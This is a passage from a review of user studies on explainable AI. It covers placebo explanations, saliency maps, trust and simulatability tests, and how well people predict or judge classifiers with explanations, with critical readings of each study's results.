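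where F is the set of all features, S runs over the sets that leave out i, and f(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in S. Suppose the baseline price is $100 a night. Knowing the number of bedrooms raises it to $140, knowing the location raises it to $120, and knowing both raises it to $200. Bedrooms add $40 if they come first and $80 if they come second, so their share is $60. Location adds $20 or $60, so its share is $40.

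This table gives the percentage of correct choices. The "dense" listings had 19 numerical features, and the "sparse" ones had eight more, most of them categorical.

| Source of the charts | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |

Random charts carry no information, so people who saw them should have been right half the time. But the screen also showed each model's error on the listing. Anyone who always picked the model with the lower error, which the instructions told people not to do, would have been right on five of the ten dense listings and six of the ten sparse ones, very close to the random group's 49.5% and 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues consider it plausible that people used the errors this way, but say this still needs its own experiment.

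On the sparse data, SHAP was 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than random charts. Without the random group, the researchers would have credited SHAP with a gain that probably came from the error figures. People who saw the true weights of ridge, a simple linear model, did 13.5 points worse on the sparse data than people who saw random numbers, although ridge had the best score of all on the dense data.

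SHAP's lead may not hold for other listings. All participants judged the same ten listings, and Dinu and colleagues found that differences between listings affected the results more than almost anything else they measured.

### Highlights in the wrong place

A random bar chart showing how much each feature matters doesn't look random, because few people know whether the number of reviews should affect an Airbnb price more than the number of bathrooms. But people can see at once when a highlight on a photograph of a dog is in the wrong place.

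In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students the answers of a simulated classifier that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. The explanations were highlights that the researchers drew on the pictures by hand. Meaningful highlights marked eyes, ears, snouts and paws, while meaningless ones marked the background or a nondescript patch of fur. A third group saw no highlights. In each group, the classifier was right on 95% of the pictures for some students and on 70% for others, giving six combinations of about ten students each.

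After seeing 40 pictures, the students predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new pictures right. Those who had seen meaningless highlights expected significantly fewer right answers than those who had seen meaningful highlights or none, whether the classifier had been 95% or 70% accurate. They also gave lower estimates when asked directly for its accuracy, but only the difference from the group without highlights was statistically significant. Students who had seen meaningful highlights did not have higher expectations than those who had seen none.

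Nourani and colleagues say that the students underestimated the classifier, given that they had watched it answer 40 times. They also note that a highlight can look meaningless and still accurately show what a model used. If a real classifier recognised dogs by the grass behind them, its score on these pictures would overstate how well it would do indoors, and people would be wise to expect less of it. The students were responding to signs of arbitrary reasoning, as explanations are supposed to help people do. Their response counts as an error in this experiment only because the highlights did not come from a model.

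Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, used real networks and a much larger group of 1,058 people. Participants guessed people's ages from photographs, and most groups also saw an estimate, which always came from the same good network. Some participants also saw a saliency map from that network, from a "spurious" network, or from a program that put random blobs near the edge of the picture. The researchers had trained the spurious network on photographs whose backgrounds they had made darker or brighter according to the person's age, so its maps often highlighted the background as well as the face.

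| What participants saw | Average error of their guesses, in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and the network's own map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and the spurious network's map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and a random map | 8.7 |
| Estimate from "Pat", a fallible AI teammate | 8.0 |

The network's estimate improved people's accuracy, but none of the maps made a significant difference. Giving the network a name and a picture of a robot had as much effect on accuracy as showing people its real map.

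Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's. Faulty maps didn't significantly reduce trust, but the margins of error leave room for a moderate effect. Random maps could have moved guesses up to about a year and a half further from the network's, a sizeable share of the usual gap. People noticed the faults only slightly. They rated how easy to understand and reasonable the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the real maps 5.37, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. One participant wrote that the model was poor at recognising faces but "the ages sound mostly correct", and so accepted its guesses.

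That was sensible here, because the network was good. Its average error on these photographs was 8.5 years, against 10.0 for unaided people, so anyone who rejected its estimates because of a faulty map would have raised a false alarm. No group saw the spurious network's estimates together with its own maps, so nobody had the chance to correctly reject a faulty network. But the participants couldn't know that the faulty maps came from somewhere else. If they had been using a network that relied on the background, its maps would probably not have warned them.

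### Trust on a questionnaire and trust in practice

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) measured participants' trust in a classifier that detects offensive tweets. Participants first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled the same tweets again, described to them as "very similar" ones, with the classifier's answer on the screen. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The researchers made the 3% version by training a good classifier on reversed labels. Some participants also saw four highlighted words per tweet, either the words that mattered most to the classifier or words picked at random.

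The researchers checked the highlights by giving each classifier only the four highlighted words. Each classifier gave its original answer at least 97% of the time when the highlights were faithful and 72% to 77% of the time when they were random.

After incomplete and inattentive responses were excluded, 286 participants remained, about 32 in each of nine groups. The last column of the table below shows how often participants who had labelled a tweet correctly switched to the classifier's wrong label.

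| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Trust on questionnaire | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

On the questionnaire, the classifier's accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and no explanation raised trust. Random highlights lowered trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, while faithful highlights did not. Both kinds slightly lowered trust in the classifier with 97% accuracy.

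People's behaviour did not match their answers. Those who saw faithful highlights from the 97% classifier reported less trust in it than those who saw none, yet they followed its mistakes six times as often. This comparison is based on very few decisions, because the classifier was so accurate that each person saw only about one mistake. The 36% figure therefore probably represents a dozen people at most, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous.

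The figures for the 76% classifier are more reliable because it made three or four mistakes per person. When the classifier was right and a person was initially wrong, the person switched to the right answer 33% of the time without highlights and 19% of the time with random ones. When both had made the same mistake, the person switched to the right answer 5% of the time without highlights and 19% with random ones. Random highlights apparently made people more suspicious of the classifier whether it was right or wrong, rather than better at judging when to follow it.

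Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier got nearly every tweet wrong, and people had just labelled the same tweets themselves. It is harder to avoid trusting a model whose faults don't show in its answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) reported that selective explanations raised people's trust in a biased model. A selective explanation can leave out the feature that people would have objected to, and it need not contain anything false or odd.

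### Explanations with nothing in them

Shymanski and colleagues expected almost any explanation to satisfy users more than none, but their own experiments did not find this.

In the first study, about 100 online workers solved chess puzzles built around two standard attacks. During practice, a program recommended a better move after each mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read what the move achieved, for instance that it attacked the king and a rook at once. The groups reported similar satisfaction, but their scores, which were higher for fewer moves and less time, differed.

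| Explanation | Practice score | Test score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations. This advantage disappeared in the test, where the informative group did significantly better than the placebo group. Comparing only the first two groups during practice would therefore have been misleading, because it would have suggested that people play chess better when told that the best move is the most advantageous one. The test scores come from 208 puzzles solved by only 70 people, so they are weaker evidence than 208 independent results would be.

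The second experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 participants choose the age at which people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. A placebo explanation stated that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits for a certain person. The informative version added that this person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. In the test, the average error was 2.52 years after informative explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after placebos. The placebo and no-explanation groups were equivalent to within half a year, the margin the researchers had chosen. Yet participants were just as satisfied with the program that gave placebos as with the one that gave informative explanations.

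In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations as lessons about the task. The results are good evidence that satisfaction doesn't measure what people have learned, but they don't show whether an explanation can expose a faulty model.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a forecasting model without human participants. The model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and language models turned its SHAP scores into short texts. Judges then classified each forecast's error as small, medium, large or very large. The placebo was a text written for a different week, so it had the style and length of a real explanation but described the wrong forecast. Judges were right 47.9% of the time with the real text, 45.8% with the placebo and 45.0% with no text.

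Two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made the 600 judgements behind these percentages, all about the same 60 weeks. The differences are too small to mean anything. In another of the paper's experiments, with the same task and information, the judges did slightly worse with the real text (39.2%) than without it (41.7%). The task may also have been too hard to show a benefit. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had a medium error, so a judge who always answered "medium" would have scored 48.3% and beaten all three groups.

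The judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.95 with the real text, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.81 without text. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. The rise was statistically significant for the real text but not quite for the placebo (p = 0.051), so their conclusion is reasonable but the evidence for it is weak.

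Another experiment is closer to the problem of catching bad models. Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting model impossible-looking inputs, such as very low recent consumption in winter, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. Without a text, the judges flagged 30% of these bad forecasts. With a text that faithfully described the model's calculation, they flagged only 15%, which the researchers call false reassurance. But the judges also wrongly flagged fewer of the good forecasts, 1.7% instead of 5%. Their ability to tell good forecasts from bad, measured by the signal detection statistic d′, was about the same in both cases (roughly 1.1), so the texts only made them more reluctant to flag forecasts. Because this experiment had no placebo group, it doesn't show whether the judges were reassured by the content of the texts or just by their presence.

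### Why nonsense can lower trust while placebos raise it

In the experiments with pets and tweets, meaningless highlights lowered trust, while empty reasons seemed to raise it at the photocopier and in the food app. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the explanations were meaningless in different ways. An empty reason, or placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous" is true and relevant but adds nothing, so it gives people nothing to disagree with. A red box on the wall behind a dog contradicts what everybody knows about recognising dogs. Shymanski and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their placebos with Nourani and colleagues' highlights.

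People also have to look closely enough to notice that an explanation is meaningless. The 60 students in Nourani and colleagues' study rated every highlight they saw. In the age-guessing experiment, people spent about six seconds on each photograph and rated the maps only once, at the end. This may partly explain why misplaced highlights had a clear effect on the students but no significant effect on the much larger group in the age-guessing experiment.

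The experiments also measured different things. Nourani and colleagues asked how accurate people thought the system was, while Chu and colleagues measured whether people used its answers. Someone can think less of a model and still follow it because they have nothing better, as the person who found the ages "mostly correct" did. Papenmeier and colleagues found opposite results for opinions and behaviour within the same group. Satisfaction is a third measure, and placebos did not raise it in either of the two experiments by Shymanski and colleagues.

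Someone trying to catch an arbitrary model can go wrong either by distrusting an odd explanation or by accepting a smooth one. If an explanation highlights the wall, the model may rely on the wall or the explanation method may be poor, and the user usually can't tell which. Distrusting the model is justified only in the first case. If an explanation is smooth and contains nothing objectionable, people may accept it whatever the model is doing, and so miss an arbitrary model.

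### What to compare an explanation with

A difference in trust or decisions between users who see explanations and users who see none doesn't show that the content of the explanations mattered. The first group also has more to look at, may take longer over each case, and may get the impression that the system was designed with care, and any of these could cause the difference. A placebo group, which sees random or meaningless explanations, is exposed to most of the same influences.

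How well this works depends on the placebo. Random scores match the format of a real explanation, but people may recognise them as nonsense, and a real explanation can then do better just because it looks plausible. A sentence that restates the answer avoids that problem, though it is often shorter and vaguer than a real explanation. An explanation taken from another case matches the real ones in style and length, but it may still show which features the model generally relies on. That could be enough for people to notice that a model uses a hospital tag in every case.

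Studies that use placebo explanations still need a group that gets no explanations. Dinu and colleagues didn't have one, so we can't tell from their results whether SHAP helped people or random charts misled them. In the chess test, the informative group scored 0.027 more than the placebo group but only 0.019 more than the group without explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The placebo may therefore have lowered scores, making good explanations look more helpful than they were.

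The output of an edge detector would be a demanding placebo to test saliency maps against, because it looks plausible but contains no information about the model. If radiologists judged networks no more accurately with real maps than with edge-detector outlines, a hospital would have little reason to pay for the maps.

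## Whether explanations help people predict a model's decisions

People can be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information, and their trust in a model can change for reasons unrelated to what its explanations reveal. Researchers therefore often test people's understanding by asking them to predict what the model will do, because those predictions can be marked right or wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They take this ability as a sign that the person understands why the model gives its outputs.

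Prediction is also a convenient test, because researchers can score people's answers against the model's own outputs without judging whether the model is any good. It remains a common test of understanding, and *CoAX* (2026), which models how people reason with explanations, treats being able to predict an AI system's decisions as a prerequisite for working with it effectively.

### Two kinds of prediction, and how answers leak

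Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns $30,000 and has missed two payments. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's answer for a given applicant, usually a new one. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts whether the model would still reject the same applicant if she had missed no payments. Some researchers instead ask people to change the application themselves so that the model would accept it. (Researchers also use the counterfactual test on language models that explain themselves, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).)

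In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people explanations in the form of feature weights, a decision tree or both. People did worse when they had to change an input than when they had to predict an answer, which the researchers attribute to having to reason backwards. Weights helped most with a model of wine quality, where the relationships were roughly linear, and trees helped most with a less linear model of mushrooms. Trees were also harder to recall than to read, so the results depended on whether people could still see the explanation.

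People can score highly on a badly designed test without learning anything about the model, for example when the explanation reveals the answer. LIME's output can include the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it for a test case can read off the prediction. A useless method that coloured each picture red when the model predicted "wolf" and blue when it predicted "husky" would earn a perfect score. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal showed people explanations during a learning phase, then tested them on new cases without explanations. In their counterfactual test, people could see an explanation of the original input but not of the changed one.

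People can also score well by doing the task themselves instead of predicting what the model will do. If a classifier names 90% of animals correctly, someone who ignores it and names the animals correctly will match its answers 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that the model was right on half of them, which reduces that person's score to 50%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues instead hid what the answers meant, calling mushrooms "Type 1" and "Type 2" in place of "edible" and "poisonous". Users wouldn't normally see a model that is wrong half the time, so scores from a balanced test are useful for comparing explanations but don't show how often people would predict the model correctly in practice.

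Hase and Bansal added two more controls. They compared people's scores with explanations to their scores after seeing the same examples without explanations, since examples alone teach people something. They also required a prediction for every case, because otherwise a method whose explanations cover only a few easy cases could look better than it is.

### Predicting a price and correcting it

People who can predict a model might also notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's actual formula rather than a post hoc explanation, and the formula is as faithful as an explanation can be.

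In the first experiment, researchers divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same ordinary apartments. The researchers chose ones for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

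People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula predicted it worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. They would have done better to follow the model, because it was more accurate than they were.

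The last two apartments were unusual. One, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment much too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The apartment had no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates than all four groups with one. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that one, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price. A second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States gave much the same results.

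The other two experiments tested possible causes. When 1,000 new participants priced every apartment before they saw a model, the visible formula no longer did any harm. In the final experiment, with 800 people, the harm returned, except among those warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. They had also suspected that people stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's price, but that can't be the whole cause, because the harm still appeared when the final experiment left out the guessing step.

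People who couldn't see the formula underestimated the model's price for the odd apartments, apparently because they assumed the model would take the layout into account. Their guesses were wrong about the model but closer to a sensible price. These experiments show that people can predict a model well without being good at correcting it. They tested only one simple formula and one kind of mistake, so they don't show that seeing how a model works generally makes people worse at catching errors.

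### Film reviews, incomes and hotel reviews

Hase and Bansal used all four of their controls to test explanations of two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census-style records whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, so there were 39 tests and 2,166 answers in total.

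The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor finds a rule, such as "the review contains 'bittersweet'", under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The prototype method points to the most similar known case. The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. The composite method combines LIME with these three. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations, with the margin of a 95% interval. The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers differently.

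| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

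Of the 20 changes, only LIME's on income records and the prototype method's on the counterfactual test are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped. But the margins of error are so wide that most of the methods could have a useful effect that the experiment missed. The prototype method is also a separate network, so its result may partly reflect a difference between models.

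One test case shows how an explanation can be accurate and still not help. The network rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and people had to predict its rating after "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. Anchor's rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" get a positive rating, which doesn't cover reviews without the word. The rating flipped to negative, but LIME had given small weights to all three changed words, so its explanation didn't suggest a flip. Only seven of 13 predictions were right.

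People's ratings of the explanations did not reliably indicate how useful the explanations were. Participants rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, so there was no clear relationship.

Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time of the test. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* by alternating two training examples with one test example. Their 173 participants worked with models that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, a task that people do only slightly better than chance. Participants first guessed a model's answer, then edited the review to make the model less confident, without changing what the review said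 about the hotel. As they typed, they could watch the model's confidence change. Explanations appeared during training but not in the tests.

The table shows results for BERT, a neural language model the researchers trained for this task. The last two rows use a simpler "student" model that was trained to imitate BERT and matched its answers on 88% of new reviews. "Cue words" are the 20 words that counted most towards each answer across all reviews.

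| Explanation during training | Correct predictions | Test reviews flipped by editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Student's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Student's word weights and cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions, even though each person's edits effectively showed them the model's answers to about 225 different texts. Poor memory and too few examples are therefore unlikely to be the only reasons that such studies find little benefit from explanations. In a separate test, even seeing the exact word weights of a simple linear model didn't help people predict its answers. But people given the list of cue words could edit test reviews to change the model's answer two and a half times as often as people without explanations.

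Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few of a model's associations without knowing how the model combines them. The associations are enough for editing, because a person who knows that certain words push the model towards "genuine" can add them, but to predict the model's answer for an unedited review they must weigh all the words together. Each LIME explanation covered a single review, and people who saw these explanations changed the model's answer on no more test reviews than people who saw none. A list that applied to every review was apparently easier to use on new ones.

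### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Results with images are more encouraging, at least for some tasks. Colin, Fel and colleagues (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2021) recruited 1,150 people online and showed each of them only one type of explanation. Participants studied five pictures with a network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without explanations. They did this three times, with different pictures each time. During the test they could look back at the pictures they had studied, so they didn't have to remember them.

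The first task was a version of the wolf and husky experiment, with a network that relied on the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a network trained on ordinary photographs often confused red foxes with kit foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong, so people couldn't predict the answers well just by recognising the animal.

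One group saw no explanations. Another saw a placebo, a map of what stands out in the picture, calculated without the network. Colin and colleagues define an explanation's utility as

P(prediction after training with explanations = f(x)) / P(prediction after training without them = f(x)),

where f(x) is the network's answer. A value above 1 means that the explanation helped.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, repeated the test with explanations meant to show not only where the network's evidence is but also what the network detects there. Their method cuts pictures into crops and records the network's internal activations for each crop in a table A. It then looks for two smaller tables of non-negative numbers whose product comes close to A:

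A ≈ U·Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a "concept", a pattern of activation that recurs across crops, and U records how strongly each crop shows it. To find out which concepts matter, CRAFT reduces their strength by random amounts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output comes from each. The user sees typical crops for the most important concepts, such as patches of snow, and a map of where each appears in the picture.

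The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. Fel and colleagues added the last two rows and took the others from the 2021 experiment. ACE is the older automatic method for finding concepts, which had often missed the hospital tag.

| Explanation | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
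| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The wolf and husky results include a comparison that LIME's inventors didn't have. Ordinary people who saw only pictures and predictions did little better than guessing, and placebo maps didn't help, so the content of the better explanations must have mattered. With CRAFT, people predicted this network's decisions almost perfectly. Those who saw CRAFT's example crops without its maps reached 84.8%, about the same as with Grad-CAM. The CRAFT participants took part later than the group without explanations, but a difference in recruitment is unlikely to have caused a gap of 33 points.

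No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues argue that maps fail when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, people still don't know what about the ears matters. In their data, maps tended to be less useful when the highlighted parts were more similar. But if this missing information were the whole problem, CRAFT should have helped, and people who used it did worse than people without explanations. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, concludes that saliency maps are good enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Three tasks are too few to establish how simple a setting must be, though spotting that a model relies on a snowy background is surely simple enough.

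### How correct an explanation has to be

Colin and colleagues measured the faithfulness of each type of map with the deletion test. They found that more faithful maps did not help people understand a model better, and if anything helped slightly less. But the types of map also differed in how cluttered and detailed they were, and either difference could have hidden a benefit of faithfulness.

Baer and colleagues describe three earlier experiments in which other researchers deliberately changed the explanations, including one in which Morrison and colleagues gave people correct or misleading explanations for identifying birds. Wrong explanations made people's answers worse. However, these experiments measured how well people did the task with an AI's help, so people may have done worse because they trusted the AI too much or too little, not because they misunderstood it. The experiments also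 compared only correct explanations and plainly wrong ones, while real methods usually produce explanations somewhere in between.

Baer and colleagues varied the correctness of explanations in steps and measured whether people could predict an AI's decisions. They simulated the AI so that they would know exactly how correct each explanation was. Its inputs were generated curves, each a random walk of 200 points with a peak or valley added across 30 neighbouring points at a random position. The simulated AI answered "Class A" if the added feature was a peak and "Class B" if it was a valley. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly find the added one without help.

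The explanation was a coloured band over the curve, made slightly noisy to look like a real feature attribution. In the 100% condition, the band covered the feature exactly. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the feature by 85%, 70% or 55%. At 70%, for example, 21 of the 30 highlighted points belonged to the feature. People also saw the bands during the test, but they couldn't get the answer from them, because the bands showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley. People couldn't use prior knowledge either, since the curves had no meaning outside the experiment.

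The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves and learned after each whether they were right. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Finally, they described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness | Participants | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
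|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Users' accuracy was 14.6 points lower with explanations that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, and 16.5 points lower at 55% correctness. Both differences are clearly larger than chance would explain. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% correctness, but this result is inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 14.8. Explanations that are 85% correct may therefore help users as much as fully correct ones, or quite a lot less.

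People's accuracy hardly changed when the bands' correctness fell from 70% to 55%, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten points or more. They interpret the results as showing a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make no difference. But at 70%, people were already only 4.4 points better than guessing, so they could not have lost another ten unless the bands had pushed them towards wrong answers. The results fit a threshold, but they also fit a simpler explanation, which is that accuracy declines steadily until people are guessing.

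Results varied widely between people. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near 50%. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the explanations thus reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, instead of just making everyone a little worse. A highlight that is 70% correct still covers most of the peak or valley, so someone who already knew the rule could probably use it. The difficulty may have been discovering the rule from 20 examples when part of each highlight was in the wrong place.

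Why so many people failed with perfect explanations is less clear. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured band and no feature of the curve, so some may not have understood what the band was for. Others may not have tried very hard, which is difficult to check online. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the bands at 70% and 55% were merely useless or misled people.

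People's sense of understanding was also a poor indicator of how accurately they predicted the AI's decisions. When explanations were 55% correct, average accuracy was close to guessing, yet 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed. These ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when explanations were fully correct, and almost not at all when they were less correct.

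The answers about the AI's pattern raise doubts about whether prediction measures understanding. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect explanations, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one, such as the general trend of the curve, and two named none. Luck doesn't explain the scores of these last 11 people, because someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more out of 20 right, and even a group of 51 guessers would probably not include one who did. They may have learned to match the shape under the band to an answer without being able to describe it. Baer and colleagues point out that such patterns are hard to put into words and that short answers are hard to code. Still, if these people had been asked to approve the AI, they would have based their approval on a rule it didn't follow.

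### Predicting a model and judging it

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of understanding: which answers are correct, which answers the model gives, and where the two differ. Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's answers, measures only the second. To recognize that a model's reasoning is arbitrary, a person has to know what its answers are based on and whether that basis is relevant to the task. Someone can have this knowledge without being able to predict the model's answers, and vice versa.

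Suppose a network estimates age from hand X-rays and answers "child" whenever it finds a hospital tag. A participant with no medical training notices that every X-ray with letters in the corner gets the answer "child", and then predicts the network's answers perfectly. She assumes that all hospitals mark children's X-rays this way, so the rule seems sensible to her. She would get full marks in a simulation test and recommend the network to a hospital that doesn't use the tag. Balancing the test cases wouldn't reveal her mistake, because she is predicting the network's answers and not estimating ages. A more faithful explanation wouldn't reveal it either, because she already knows what the network uses.

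A reader who sees the word "Posting" highlighted as evidence of atheism knows that something is wrong with the newsgroup classifier. But the classifier also uses many other words, and the reader doesn't know how they combine in a new message. He might predict its answers no better than someone who had never seen an explanation, and a simulation test would then count the explanation as a failure even though it had revealed the problem. The hotel review experiment suggests that this can happen in practice, because the people with cue words had learned enough about the model to manipulate it but predicted its answers no better than people without explanations.

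A forward simulation result therefore doesn't prove whether an explanation helps people catch arbitrary models. The wolf and husky task may make forward simulation look like a better measure than it is, because the network followed one simple rule and everybody knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. Anyone who could state the rule could both predict the network's decisions and reject the network.

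Counterfactual questions are a better test of whether people can judge a model's reasoning if researchers choose the changes carefully. Predicting the effect of random changes to the words of a film review mostly tests people's general knowledge of the model. If people instead have to predict what happens when someone removes the tag from an X-ray, or replaces the snow behind a husky with grass, a right answer shows that they know which feature the model depends on. Researchers would still need to ask them separately whether a good model should depend on that feature. They would need to ask this about sensible models as well as arbitrary ones, to count how often people wrongly judge a sensible model to be arbitrary.

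The experiment with curves could not address that question, because the simulated AI was always right and its rule was correct by definition. Baer and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the AI sometimes follows a spurious pattern, and the explanations either show this pattern accurately or point to the feature the AI should have used. The second kind of explanation would be reassuring but unfaithful, and users would have to notice that it didn't match the AI's answers.

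## Whether simple tests foretell results on real decisions

A proxy task, or simplified test, that asks people to predict a model's answer makes them pay attention to the model. Someone making their own decision at work may barely glance at an explanation, so the explanations that do best on the proxy task could differ from the ones that help in practice. Several experiments have tested whether proxy tasks, ratings and functional metrics predict how well people decide with a model's help.

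### Judging the fat on a plate

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the same 24 pictures of meals for a proxy task and a decision task. In the proxy task, 183 people learned how much fat each plate contained and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a certain percentage. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation, which was right for 75% of the plates.

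For half of the plates, the AI explained its answer by showing four pictures of meals it classed as similar, and for the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation could expose a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which anyone could see by comparing the pictures.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
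|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

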